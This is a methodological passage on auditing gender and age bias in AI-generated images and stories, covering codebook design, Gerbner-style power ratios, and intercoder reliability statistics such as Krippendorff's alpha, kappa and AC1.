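Weinmann and colleagues give a full example of such coding on recent image generators. They collected images from DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion SDXL and Midjourney 6.1 in early March 2025 and again four weeks later. Every prompt began "color portrait photograph of a" and ended with one of five descriptions. They generated 192 images each for "person", "warm person" and "competent person" to test how often women appeared, and 384 each for "man" and "woman" to test how the generators presented men and women.

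One researcher coded the gender of each person in the first group of images, and another independently coded a fifth of them with identical results. These are the numbers of women:

| Prompt | DALL·E 3 (of 64) | Stable Diffusion (of 64) | Midjourney (of 64) | All (of 192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 31 (48.4%) | 56 (87.5%) | 54 (84.4%) | 141 (73.4%) |
| Warm person | 29 (45.3%) | 52 (81.3%) | 56 (87.5%) | 137 (71.4%) |
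| Competent person | 18 (28.1%) | 0 (0%) | 27 (42.2%) | 45 (23.4%) |

When the prompt included the word "competent", the number of women Stable Diffusion drew fell from 56 to zero. Midjourney still drew women in 27 of 64 images, which doesn't differ significantly from an even split. The totals therefore average three quite different generators.

Weinmann and colleagues summarise the effect of "competent" with an odds ratio of 9.03, which is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. The odds of a man are the number of men divided by the number of women. These odds rose from 0.36 (51/141) to 3.27 (147/45), about nine times as high. The share of men rose from 26.6% to 76.6%, so a man was just under three times as likely to appear.

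Images of a "person" unexpectedly showed mostly women, and Weinmann and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Developers may have overcorrected an earlier bias, or the generators may associate colourful portraits with women. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* had already reported that an earlier version of Stable Diffusion showed women in 66% of images of a "person", while DALL-E 2 showed men in 70%. "Warm" had no significant effect, but the test was flawed because some images may have shown people who were literally warm, in woolly hats.

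For presentation, the researchers compared the images of men and women on three measures:

- **Face-ism** is the tendency to give men's faces more of the picture. The face filled 13% of the image on average for men and 10% for women. The difference was clear for DALL·E and Midjourney but absent for Stable Diffusion, which mostly produced close portraits of everyone.
- **Smiling** was stronger among women. The corners of the mouth curved by an average of 16.6 degrees for women and 14.0 for men, among the faces that smiled at all.
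- **Head canting**, the sideways tilt, averaged 7.7 degrees for women and 5.6 for men. DALL·E showed the largest difference, Stable Diffusion a small one and Midjourney no significant one.

Only DALL·E showed the expected difference on all three measures. An audit that tested only Midjourney, and only for head canting, would have found no difference.

Weinmann and colleagues also defined face-ism differently from earlier researchers, who divided the height of the face by the height of the visible body. They instead divided the area of the face by the area of the whole image. The two measures were closely correlated (0.87) in a check of 30 images, but they could still differ in a picture of a small figure in a large landscape, so a codebook should specify which measure to use.

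### Trying the codes before using them

The curve of the mouth replaced a yes-or-no smile code that had varied too little within each generator to compare women and men. Across all the portraits, 66% of the faces smiled, but the variation came almost entirely from differences between generators. All 258 DALL·E faces smiled, as did 97.3% of those from Stable Diffusion and two of the 256 from Midjourney.

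Pooling the images in a pilot would have hidden this. The auditor has to tabulate each code separately for each generator, and ideally for each prompt. Twenty images from each generator would have been enough to reveal the problem.

The pilot also has to use the real prompts. *The Digital Mirror* coded smiling in DALL·E 3 images of people at work, where the code distinguished women from men well, with 66.7% of the women and 27.6% of the men smiling. But the same model made everyone smile in portraits. The study also had a category for a "focused" expression, which applied to 49.3% of DALL·E's men and 23.1% of its women. A yes-or-no code for smiling would have grouped these focused faces with blank ones.

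A code that never varies can still be informative. All 64 competent people that Stable Diffusion generated were men, which is a finding because the claim was about how often women appear. The smile code failed because it was meant to compare women with men, which is impossible when everyone has the same code.

Replacing a code partway through also changes the claim. Weinmann and colleagues had predicted that women would smile more often, but the new measure showed that they smiled more strongly. The new measure excluded Midjourney, whose images had almost no smiles. An auditor who finds the problem in a pilot can restate the claim before registering it. Human coders could then use an ordered scale, such as no smile, closed-mouth smile and smile with teeth showing.

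Pilots can also expose bad exclusion rules. Weinmann and colleagues replaced portraits in which a turned head hid one eye, because their measurements needed a full face. In an audit of Goffman's licensed withdrawal, the same rule would exclude some of the best examples. Coders in that audit should keep such images, record the averted gaze and mark the smile as "cannot tell".

Finally, a pilot lets the auditor notice what the codebook leaves out. After finishing their analysis, Weinmann and colleagues remarked that none of the images showed a visibly disabled person, and that only Midjourney had produced some range of body types. They hadn't planned to study either, so they had no coding rule or test of agreement for these observations. Adding an entry for visible disability before the main coding begins means writing one more definition and filling in one more column.

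## Coding characters and plots in generated stories

A picture can show who is working and who is watching. A story also shows who gets into trouble and who gets out of it, which a count of characters doesn't record. If every woman in a set of stories waits for a man to solve her problem, the women have no power over the plot, even if they make up half the characters.

Sometimes even the characters' roles match, and only the explanations for their behavior differ. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) describes AI-generated storyboards in which a truck driver and an optometrist both fail to help with an event. The truck driver is confused or incompetent, while the optometrist has too much work. A coder who recorded only who failed would code both characters the same way.

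### Who commits violence and who suffers it

Gerbner's project measured power in television drama by coding violence. Its coders counted open physical force that hurt or killed someone, or that made people act against their will for fear of injury or death. They didn't count idle threats or insults, and they counted a pie in the face only if it hurt.

Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980), in *Violence Profile No. 11*, argue that violence in a plot shows who is strong and who is weak. Their coders noted whether each major character committed violence, suffered it, did both or neither. For each group of characters, the researchers counted those who committed violence and those who suffered it, then divided the larger count by the smaller. A plus sign means more of the group committed violence, a minus sign means more suffered it, and 1.00 means the counts are equal.

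Here is an invented example:

| Group | Characters | Commit violence | Suffer violence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 42 | −1.05 |
| Women | 50 | 10 | 15 | −1.50 |

Men are victims more often than women, both in number and as a share of their group (42% against 30%). But the men commit violence about as often as they suffer it, while the women suffer it more often than they commit it. The ratio describes only this balance, so an auditor should report the counts beside it.

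In prime-time drama from 1969 to 1979, 60.3% of the major male characters and 40.2% of the female ones were involved in violence. For each character who committed violence, 1.07 suffered it among men and 1.25 among women. The gap between the sexes was much wider among older characters. Six older women suffered violence for each one who committed it, while 1.15 older men committed it for each one who suffered it.

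Such ratios can be based on very few characters. Gerbner and colleagues report that in weekend children's programmes, 17 older women suffered violence for every 10 who committed it, but their eleven years of samples contained only six older women in major roles. The published percentages imply that five of them suffered violence and three committed it. If one more had committed violence, the ratio would have changed from −1.67 to −1.25.

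The signs are also awkward, because −1.05 and +1.05 look far apart but describe nearly the same balance. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), a study of stories from five older language models, avoids this problem with a "subordination ratio", which divides a group's share of subordinate roles by its share of dominant ones, so anything above 1 means subordination. Separate ratios for each topic also showed a difference that a single ratio would have obscured. In stories about learning, the median for white female characters was 0.25, which made them dominant four times as often as subordinate. In stories about work, white male characters dominated in every model, with a median of 0.69.

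### Objections to a single index

Gerbner's project also combined its counts into a yearly Violence Index:

VI = %P + 2(R/P) + 2(R/H) + %V + %K

%P is the percentage of programmes with any violence. R/P and R/H are the numbers of violent episodes per programme and per hour. %V is the percentage of major characters who commit or suffer violence, and %K is the percentage who kill or are killed. For 1979, the first four terms come to 81.0 + 10.0 + 16.2 + 62.7 = 169.9, and adding the %K term brings the index to 174.

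Critics said that combining the five parts mixed unlike measures and that doubling the two rates was arbitrary. Nancy Signorielli, who coordinated the research, answers them in a chapter of *Broadcasting Research Methods* (Dominick and Fletcher, 1985). In prime-time programmes the five parts rose and fell together closely, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89 (1 would be perfect consistency). Doubling the two rates raised the alpha by about 0.05. In children's programmes the alpha was only 0.66, partly because killing was less common where other violence was more frequent.

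These replies show that the parts are correlated, at least in the evening, but they don't justify the formula's assumption that one extra violent episode per hour matters as much as two extra percentage points of violent programmes.

The television network CBS, whose programmes were among those measured, objected that the parts of the index could move in different directions. Signorielli replied that this is true of any index, including gross national product, and that the project always published the parts separately. The second point is the better defence, because similar totals can come from very different parts. In 1979, CBS scored 173 in prime time and NBC 175, but 79.2% of CBS's programmes contained violence, with an average of 5.4 episodes of violence per programme, compared with 70.6% and an average of 7.9 for NBC.

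The index has a worse defect for a study of power, because it counts attackers and victims together. If they had all swapped roles in 1979, the index would still have been 174, and only the ratios would have changed. An auditor of generated stories who combines problems solved, help received and happy endings into an "empowerment score" will lose the same information.

### Entries for a plot

Few generated stories about saving money or making friends contain a fight, so auditors need other signs of power. Media researchers have used some of them before. *Broadcasting Research Methods* mentions a study by Dominick, Richman and Wurtzel of how characters on children's programmes solved their problems. A codebook for short generated stories could begin with these entries:

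| Entry and codes | Rule | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| **Protagonist:** name or description | The character whose difficulty the plot follows, whoever tells the story | A boy narrates his grandmother's trouble with a bus app: the grandmother |
| **Source of the problem:** own mistake or limitation, another person, institution or technology, accident or illness, several, none | Code what the text blames | An app's print is too small for a man with weak eyes: technology if the text blames the print, limitation if it blames his eyes |
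| **Solver:** protagonist alone, mainly protagonist, both equally, mainly someone else, nobody | Ask who takes the steps that end the problem | A granddaughter explains scams and her grandfather later spots one himself: mainly protagonist |
| **Helper:** none, or one row for each helper with age group and relationship | The help must change what the protagonist knows or can do | A friend says "you can do it": none |
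| **Outcome:** gets what they wanted, gets part of it, doesn't get it, unclear | Compare the ending with the protagonist's stated aim and ignore the mood | A man wants to keep his house as it is, and his daughter cheerfully renovates it: doesn't get it |

Accidents belong under the source of the problem. In the dispute over television violence, CBS left most accidents and natural disasters out of its counts, while Gerbner's project included them. Signorielli defends including them on the grounds that there are no accidents in fiction, because a writer puts each one there for a purpose. A language model may have no purpose, but the argument still applies to a set of outputs, because falls and illnesses that keep happening to the same kind of character form a pattern in the set.

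To calculate a Gerbner-style ratio for help, the auditor needs to code both giving and receiving it. Suppose the protagonist, a retired electrician, accepts a lesson in online banking from a neighbour and then rewires the neighbour's kitchen. If the auditor codes only who helped the protagonist, he appears only as someone who needed help. A coding sheet with one row per named character and separate columns for help given and help received records both.

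The storyboards with the truck driver and the optometrist suggest adding a column for the stated reason a character fails or needs help. Its categories could be lack of ability, lack of time, bad luck and other people's actions.

### When the text doesn't say

Stories often leave out details that pictures have to show, such as a nurse's apparent age or skin tone. Coders who fill in these details with whatever seems likely may be relying on the assumption that the audit is meant to examine. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund found that dominant identities often served as the default in stories generated in Swedish and English. A coder who records every character of unstated race as white adopts the same default.

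Leaving these characters out of the data doesn't solve the problem either, since what the stories leave unstated may be part of the pattern. Gillespie's "presumably straight" code was a compromise that kept doubtful couples separate from explicit ones. Finkley and colleagues similarly used different codes for talking animals with masculine pronouns, feminine pronouns, neutral pronouns and no pronoun. They thought "it" and a repeated "the pig" served much the same purpose in these stories, but kept the codes apart and reported the results both separately and combined. The separation matters more in stories about people, because "they" may be a deliberate choice for a non-binary character.

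Setting the unstated cases aside changes the ranking of the models, as these calculations from the published figures show:

| Source of the stories | Masculine, as a share of all stories | Masculine, as a share of gendered stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 97% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 99% |
| OLMo3 7B | 11.5% | 78% |
| Human readers | 39.8% | 75% |

Mistral's model looks less masculine than the human readers by the first measure, but it is the most masculine of all by the second, because it produced only nine female animals in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. An auditor should report both figures, as with the unclear settings in Luyt's advertisements.

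It also helps to record the evidence for each code separately from the code itself. For gender, one column could hold the code and another its basis: an explicit statement, a pronoun, a word such as "wife", or only a name. Readers who distrust guesses from names can then drop those cases and recalculate. Coders also need to check what each pronoun refers to. In a sentence about a bear, a farmer and a jar of honey, they have to work out which is "she" and which is "it".

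Age is harder to code because the clues are themselves stereotypes. Suppose a story about career growth gives no age, and the coder decides that someone hoping for promotion must be about 27. The audit may then report that stories about careers feature young people, even though part of that finding comes from the coder's assumption. A safer coding sheet has one column for a stated age or decade, another for facts such as "has grandchildren" or "is in her first job", and a third for a broad estimate, with "cannot tell" as an option.

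### 594 stories about growing older

In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) applied several of these ideas to age. They asked three models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B) for 500-word stories on 22 everyday topics, including debt repayment, making friends, civic duty and online banking. Each prompt asked for a story "for an older adult", "for a younger adult" or "for a person". Running each prompt three times on each model produced 594 stories, 198 for each wording. An AI model then coded every story for the protagonist's age, who resolved the central problem, and whether a substantial helper was younger, older or of similar age.

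| | "A younger adult" | "A person" | "An older adult" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age of protagonist | 23 | 30 | 72 |
| Protagonists aged 40 to 59 | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Protagonist solves the problem | 57% | 68% | 46% |
| Someone of another generation helps | 30% | Not reported | 55% |

When the prompt left age open, the models wrote mostly about people near 30 and almost never about middle-aged people. Only 15 of the 198 protagonists in these stories were 60 or older, and all 15 came from Gemini. A second method, which didn't depend on estimated ages, gave a similar result. It used software to represent each text as a list of numbers, with similar texts close together. On every topic except current politics (21 of 22), the stories for "a person" were closer to those for a younger adult than to those for an older one.

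The exact ages are somewhat uncertain, because only 24% of the stories for "a person" stated an age, and the coding instructions required a number every time ("Never use null"). The median was also 30 among the stories that did state an age, which supports 30 as the overall default. The medians for single topics, such as 26 for career growth and 38 for new technology, are less reliable, because each topic had only nine stories and most of these ages must have been guessed from circumstances in the topic itself.

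In about 55% of the stories for older adults, a younger character helped the protagonist, while a peer of the protagonist's own age helped in 8%. No older protagonist in GPT-5's stories got help from a peer, although peers helped in 32% of its stories for younger adults. Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur.

However, "younger" is an imprecise code because it depends on the protagonist's age. A 50-year-old helper could be the younger daughter of a 72-year-old protagonist or the older boss of a 23-year-old one. The helpers in both kinds of story could therefore be middle-aged, in which case the set does include middle-aged people, but in supporting roles. Coding each helper's own age group would show whether it does.

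Older protagonists solved the central problem in 46% of their stories and younger ones in 57%. The researchers kept the three repeats of each prompt together when they calculated their intervals, and the difference was not statistically significant. If they had wrongly treated the 396 stories as independent, the gap would have been about 2.2 standard errors, enough to call it significant.

The models also differed in a way the average doesn't show. Gemini's older and younger protagonists solved the problem equally often (58%), and GPT-5's almost equally often (47% and 48%). Llama's older protagonists solved it 33% of the time and its younger ones 64%. That gap would be about 2.2 standard errors even if the three repeats of each prompt had been identical. But a gap chosen after seeing the results, because it was the most striking of three, should be tested again on new stories.

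The study's design affects how these numbers can be interpreted. The coding instructions offered three options for who resolved the problem: the protagonist "alone", mainly someone else, or both equally. None of these fits a protagonist who does most of the work with a little help, and such stories may be more common among older protagonists, who received more help. The word "for" in the prompts is also ambiguous, as Sojib and colleagues acknowledge. It can refer to the reader instead of the protagonist, as it does when Muthukumarana and colleagues ask for bedtime stories for a daughter or a son. A story about online banking written *for* an older reader might include a patient grandson because it is meant to teach. Running the same topics with "about an older adult" would test whether this ambiguity affected the results. Six of the 22 topics concerned technology, where a younger helper is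 an obvious plot device, so a different list might well have produced stories with less help.

### What close reading adds

One of Llama's stories about career growth introduces its heroine with the words "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change". A story that begins this way can still receive favourable codes for protagonist, solver and outcome, even though "despite" implies that ambition is unexpected at her age. The success that follows is impressive only to a reader who shares that expectation. In another story, the protagonist learns to present with confidence "without apologizing for her age", which suggests that an apology might have been due.

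Sojib and colleagues found such phrases by reading the stories. All five researchers first read every story about automated systems for younger and older adults, noted recurring ideas and agreed on a list of themes. For each of the other topics, they generally read only the first of each model's three repeats. In total, they read about 144 of the 396 stories.

Reading the stories also showed different kinds of help. In one story, a grandson helps his grandmother use a transit app by enlarging its text and teaching her the touchscreen gestures. In another, a daughter decides to renovate her father's longtime home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad." One "smart" refrigerator locks its owner's protein drawer for his protection. A code for "younger helper" covers both the grandson and the daughter, though only the daughter makes a decision for the older person.

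Quotations, by contrast, don't show how common a theme is. The study reports that stories "sometimes" or "often" framed achievement this way but gives no count, so a reader can't tell whether Margaret is typical or just the best example. Counting the theme requires a codebook entry with a rule for applying it. For instance, coders could mark "success against age" when the narrator or a character presents age as a reason to expect failure and the protagonist then succeeds. Margaret's sentence would qualify if she gets her new career. A story in which a man receives an innovation award instead of a retirement plaque would go under a separate code for implied contrasts, because the reader has to infer the conclusion.

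The coders should also apply the entry to younger protagonists. If "wise beyond his years" turns up as often as "despite her age", the models tend to present any achievement as surprising, and the finding is not specific to old age. The coders should also count the theme in stories that nobody read while devising the entry, because a theme nearly always looks common in the stories that suggested it.

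*TALES* (2025) shows that this can work on a larger scale. It examines how generated stories misrepresent cultural identities from India. The researchers drew up a list of types of misrepresentation from focus groups and surveys with members of the communities concerned. Annotators then marked each instance in the text, producing more than 2,900 marked passages in 540 stories. Because each mark is attached to particular words, readers can check any total against the passages counted in it.

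An auditor who has coded all 198 stories about older adults can then use the counts to choose which ones to reread, such as those in which the protagonist had no helper or had a peer's help, and check what made them different. Stories that make the reader uneasy even though their codes look favourable are also worth collecting, since they usually point to an entry missing from the codebook. In this study, the missing entry is who made the decisions. With it, the daughter's renovation and the grandson's lesson would get different codes, and the auditor could compare how often younger and older protagonists lose control of their own homes.

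## Training coders and measuring their agreement

One coder might record that the daughter in the renovation story made the decision alone, while another might record a joint decision because the father never objects. If coders often differ like this, the audit's totals depend on who did the coding. Auditors therefore measure intercoder reliability, the degree to which people who independently apply the same codebook produce the same data.

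Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to a program for coding texts, separates three properties that people often confuse. Coding is stable if one coder gives the same codes on another day, replicable if different coders do so with the same instructions, and accurate if the codes match a trusted standard. Accuracy would be the best property to test, but newly generated stories have no such standard, so analysts usually test replicability. Two coders can agree perfectly and still be wrong, for example if both take every woman in scrubs for a nurse and every man in scrubs for a doctor.

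### From training to the final coding

Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, recommend a sequence of tests that suits an audit with little change:

1. Train the coders on outputs from outside the sample. They code a few, compare notes and argue, and the auditor revises the codebook until new outputs stop raising new questions.
2. Run a pilot test on about 30 fresh outputs, with each coder working alone. If agreement is poor on any variable, revise the codebook and repeat the test on different outputs.
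3. Draw a random subset of the real sample and have at least two coders code all of it, without consulting each other.
4. Calculate reliability for each variable from these original codes, and keep a copy of them.
5. Code the rest of the sample, and settle the disagreements in the subset by a rule chosen in advance.

For the subset in step 3, Lombard and colleagues suggest at least 50 units or 10% of the sample, and seldom more than 300. An audit of 2,000 stories would need 200. A small subset is a weak test because even if two coders agree on all 50 outputs, their true disagreement rate could still be about 6% by the rule of three. Weinmann and colleagues' coders agreed perfectly, but only on gender, which is easy to code in a portrait. The subset should also include every model and as many prompts as possible, because ten images from one prompt may pose the same coding problem ten times.

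Coders can easily spoil an agreement test by talking to each other. Krippendorff warns that discussing the instructions, settling doubts by consensus or recruiting close acquaintances raises agreement without making the data more replicable. Two people who have talked through forty hard cases share rules that a third person with only the codebook can't follow. Those rules belong in the codebook before the test begins. If the test fails, the next one needs new outputs, because coders will remember what they decided about the old ones.

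Auditors can settle the remaining disagreements by picking one coder's answer at random, taking a majority vote among three coders, asking an expert, or having the coders discuss each case. In their study of 200 articles, Lombard and colleagues had two of their team code the same 128 and picked an answer at random where the two disagreed. Discussion can recover things that one coder overlooked, though a junior coder may simply defer to a senior one. The reliability figure has to come from the codes assigned before any disagreements were settled.

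Discussion also corrects only the outputs that two people coded. If it mostly adds disabled characters whom one coder missed, the recorded share of disabled characters will be higher in the 200 double-coded stories than in the other 1,800, for reasons unrelated to the model. Random selection avoids this problem.

Auditors have to report reliability separately for each variable because an average can hide low values. An average of 0.80 could combine 0.98 for a character's gender with 0.62 for who solved the problem, and the audit's main claim may depend on the second variable. Of the 137 articles in Lombard and colleagues' sample that reported reliability, only 41% gave it for any specific variable.

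### Four measures of agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of units to which two coders give the same code. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the codes have no connection with the material. Lombard and colleagues give an example in which two coders each answer "yes" for 90 of 100 units. Both answer "yes" for 81 units and "no" for one, so they agree on 82%. They would average the same agreement if each assigned the 90 "yes" codes at random.

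Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa correct for this with the same formula:

(*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

*A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, both are 0.82, so both coefficients are zero. (Lombard and colleagues print 0.05 for pi, apparently a slip.)

The two coefficients differ in how they estimate chance agreement. *Scott's pi* pools the codes of both coders. If a share *p* of the pooled codes is "yes", chance agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². *Cohen's kappa* uses each coder's codes separately. If one coder codes a share *a* of the units as "yes" and the other a share *b*, chance agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

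*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) objects that kappa can be higher when coders disagree systematically. Suppose two coders agree on 40 "yes" and 40 "no" images and disagree on 20. If each says "yes" to ten of the disputed images, kappa is 0.60. If one coder says "yes" to all 20, kappa rises to 0.62, although that coder now reports a "yes" share of 60% and the other reports 40%. Pi is 0.60 in both cases. An auditor estimating a share should prefer pi, because one-sided disagreement does more damage to the estimate.

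*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. For two coders and a yes-or-no variable, both are simple to derive. If the coders disagree on *d* of *N* images, *D*ₒ is *d*/*N*. To find *D*ₑ, put all *n* = 2*N* codes in one pool, with *n*₁ "yes" and *n*₀ "no", and draw two at random without putting the first one back. They can differ as "yes" then "no" or as "no" then "yes", and each order has probability *n*₀*n*₁ / [*n*(*n* − 1)]. So:

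*D*ₑ = 2*n*₀*n*₁ / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Dividing one by the other gives a formula that anyone can work out on a pocket calculator:

α = 1 − (*n* − 1)*d* / (*n*₀*n*₁)

With two coders and unordered categories, alpha is nearly the same as pi. But alpha also works with more than two coders, with missing codes, and with ordered scales, where it treats a small difference between codes as less disagreement than a large one.

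### The same 96% agreement, twice

Suppose two coders look for a feature in 100 images and disagree on four. The table shows two ways this could happen. The intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples whole images.

| | Feature in about half the images | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "yes" | 48 | 1 |
| Both say "no" | 48 | 95 |
| They disagree | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 96% | 96% |
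| "Yes" and "no" codes in the pool | 100 and 100 | 6 and 194 |
| Observed disagreement | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.503 | 0.058 |
| Alpha | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 95% interval for alpha | 0.84 to 0.98 | −0.03 to 0.80 |

With the rare feature, two codes drawn at random would nearly always both be "no", so chance alone would produce very little disagreement. The coders' four disagreements are most of the number expected by chance. Alpha is also unstable here because it depends on so few images. It would have been 0.56 if the coders had agreed on "yes" for one of the four disputed images, and −0.02 if they had disagreed on the single image that both marked "yes".

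Variables like this are common in generated sets. Modal generation gives most outputs the same code, and auditors are often interested in the group that rarely appears, like the one queer couple in Gillespie's 198 love stories. When a feature never appears, alpha is undefined because observed and expected disagreement are both zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes skewed labels as common in safety evaluation too. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, but their kappa was 0.00.

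Calculating alpha separately for each prompt or generator makes the problem worse, because each subset is more uniform than the full set. *RedactionBench* (2026) reports separate alphas for text that annotators nearly always or almost never chose to redact, but only to show how they fail.

### How much agreement is enough

By Krippendorff's convention, researchers can rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.800 and draw tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.800. At 0.800, coders disagree a fifth as often as chance would predict, and at 0.667 a third as often. This doesn't explain why a fifth should be acceptable and a quarter doubtful. Other scales are more lenient. The software package *krippendorffsalpha* (2021) uses one that labels values from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial", but notes that the right threshold may depend on the context.

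An estimate of alpha also has a margin of error, which matters when the estimate is near a threshold. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five coders judged whether 40 newspaper articles presented a political challenger as a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner, though not every coder judged every article. Treating the four codes as an ordered scale gave an alpha of 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Using a bootstrap, they estimated about a 1% chance that the true value was below a threshold of 0.70 and a 95% chance that it was below one of 0.80.

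If Hayes and Krippendorff had treated the four codes as unordered, alpha would have been only 0.48. About 95% of the disagreements were between neighbouring codes, and the ordered version of alpha treats these as minor. A three-step smile scale should also be treated as ordered. But the auditor should choose the version before seeing the results, and should also report the unordered alpha if the analysis depends on the difference between "competitive" and "somewhat competitive".

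Their bootstrap redraws pairs of judgments, but the six pairs from an article with four coders aren't independent of each other, so redrawing whole articles is safer. An audit with several outputs per prompt should redraw whole prompts, as it does for the shares.

It would be better to base the agreement threshold on the claim the audit makes. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, criticise rules of thumb as arbitrary and propose simulation instead. They took 300 time measurements from a video task, added systematic and random errors to create 4,900 hypothetical evaluators, and related agreement to the size of the error. An auditor can similarly change a few per cent of the codes at random, then change them only for women or only for one model, and check whether the conclusion still holds. Coding errors large enough to obscure a 3-point gap between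 two groups will usually leave a 40-point gap visible. Random errors tend to shrink a gap, but errors that affect one group more than another can create one, and an auditor can't tell from alpha which kind is present.

### The dispute over rare categories

By these conventions, the coders who agreed on 96 of 100 images fail whenever the feature is rare, a result that critics of alpha consider absurd.

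Zhao, Liu and Deng (2012), in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, examined 22 coefficients and concluded that the field needed a new one. They object mainly to what chance correction assumes about coders. A later version of the argument illustrates the assumption with two coders who draw marbles before each decision, code at random if the colours match, and code honestly only if they don't. Real coders try to get every case right and guess only when a case is hard, so a formula that removes the maximum possible amount of guessing will also remove a lot of honest agreement.

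The statistician Kilem Gwet objects on similar grounds. Kappa and its relatives estimate chance agreement from all the codes, which in his view treats every code as a guess. In Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, the estimate of chance agreement falls as the codes become more unevenly spread across the categories. AC1 would be 0.92 for the balanced images above and 0.96 for the rare feature.

The argument was sharpest over a hypothetical medical test that two doctors each use on the same 1,000 people. Each doctor diagnoses a rare disease in one person, but they choose different people, so they agree on the other 998 and alpha is just below zero. *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients* (Gwet, 2013) quotes Krippendorff's reply that such a test is "totally unreliable indeed", because the doctors never agree on who is ill. Nobody should accept treatment based on its results.

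Gwet replied that a measure of agreement should be high when people agree, and that whether a test can find a rare disease is an important but separate question that calls for a different kind of study. He added that alpha is still about zero when the disease is so common that each doctor finds just one healthy person and they agree on the 998 who are ill. The disagreement is partly over the word "reliability". The critics use it to mean agreement, as the title of their rejoinder, *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, indicates, while Krippendorff uses it to mean the degree to which researchers can rely on the data.

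Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested the disputed measures experimentally in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, so the researchers knew every right answer. From 9,950 pairs of judgments, they assembled 384 coding sessions that differed in difficulty, number of categories and skew. As the skew increased from an even split to 99-to-1, average alpha fell from 0.37 to about 0.04, while true reliability stayed at about 0.55. Percent agreement was the best predictor of true reliability, explaining 84% of its variance compared with 31% for alpha, but it overestimated true reliability by 13 points on average. AC1 came closest to the true values.

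This is good evidence that alpha overestimates how much people guess. It is weaker evidence for percent agreement, because Zhao and colleagues calculated true reliability by subtracting lucky agreement from percent agreement, which bound the two measures to be correlated. Their measure of true reliability also averages over all the bars, so in a 99-to-1 session it depends very little on how well people coded the rare category, which is often the one an auditor cares about. Critics have not settled on a replacement either. *Factors affecting intercoder reliability* favoured Maxwell's RE, an older coefficient, over both alpha and AC1, based on a simulation.

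A calculation shows what is at stake in an audit. Suppose that two coders look for visible disability. Each misses 10% of the people who have one and wrongly marks 2% of those who don't, and their errors are independent. Only the share of disabled people in the images changes:

| | Half the people are disabled | 3% are disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 89% | 96% |
| AC1 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
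| Alpha | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| "Yes" codes that are wrong | 2% | 42% |

The coders are equally skilled in both columns, so a low alpha doesn't prove careless coding, as the critics say. But in the second column more than four in ten "yes" codes are wrong, and each coder would report a share of 4.6% instead of 3%. Percent agreement and AC1 both rise as the data on disabled people get worse. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) cites Kraemer and colleagues, who defend kappa on the related ground that high reliability is very difficult to achieve with any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike.

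For an audit, Krippendorff's argument is stronger whenever the claim is about the rare group itself, such as how disabled people look or whether one model depicts twice as many of them as another. If the claim is only that disabled people are a small minority in the images, the data can support it despite the low alpha, because both coders would put the share below 5%.

### Reporting a lopsided variable

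Lombard and colleagues accepted a variable in their own study if alpha was at least 0.70 or percent agreement was at least 90%. The 90% rule is too lenient for an audit. If 3% of the couples in a set of stories are queer, a coder who marks every couple as straight without reading the stories will agree with a careful coder 97% of the time, but their alpha will be −0.01.

Testing the coders on a set with more of the rare cases works better, because four or five natural cases are too few to show whether they can recognise the category. An auditor can search the sample for likely cases, or ask the model for them, and mix them with ordinary outputs. The coders shouldn't know how many to expect. The auditor has to report that the test set was enriched, because the coders in the table above would score 0.78 on an even mixture and 0.51 on the set that the auditor is describing. Cases the model writes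 on request may also be easier to recognise. A requested story about two husbands will probably make the marriage obvious, while an unprompted one may mention it in half a sentence. None of the added outputs should count towards the audit's shares.

The auditor should also publish the table of codes: how many outputs both coders marked "yes", how many only the first did, how many only the second did, and how many neither did. These four numbers let readers calculate whichever coefficient they prefer and see whether one coder marked "yes" more often than the other. With one more line, the auditor can report alpha and its interval beside percent agreement. The *krippendorffsalpha* package can also show how much the result depends on any single output or coder.

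When a rare category is central to the audit, it is safest for two people to code that variable in the whole sample. Rechecking every "yes" code and a random selection of the "no" codes takes less work. Rechecking only the "yes" codes would remove false alarms but leave missed cases uncorrected, which lowers the category's measured share.

### Who should code

Krippendorff wants coders to be replaceable, so their qualifications should be common enough that another team could find similar people, and they should share only written instructions. He advises against using coders with a stake in the outcome. Lombard and colleagues prefer that the researchers not code either, because agreement among researchers is poor evidence that outsiders could apply the codebook. In an audit, hiding the model's name from coders also helps, particularly if the auditor works for a competitor.

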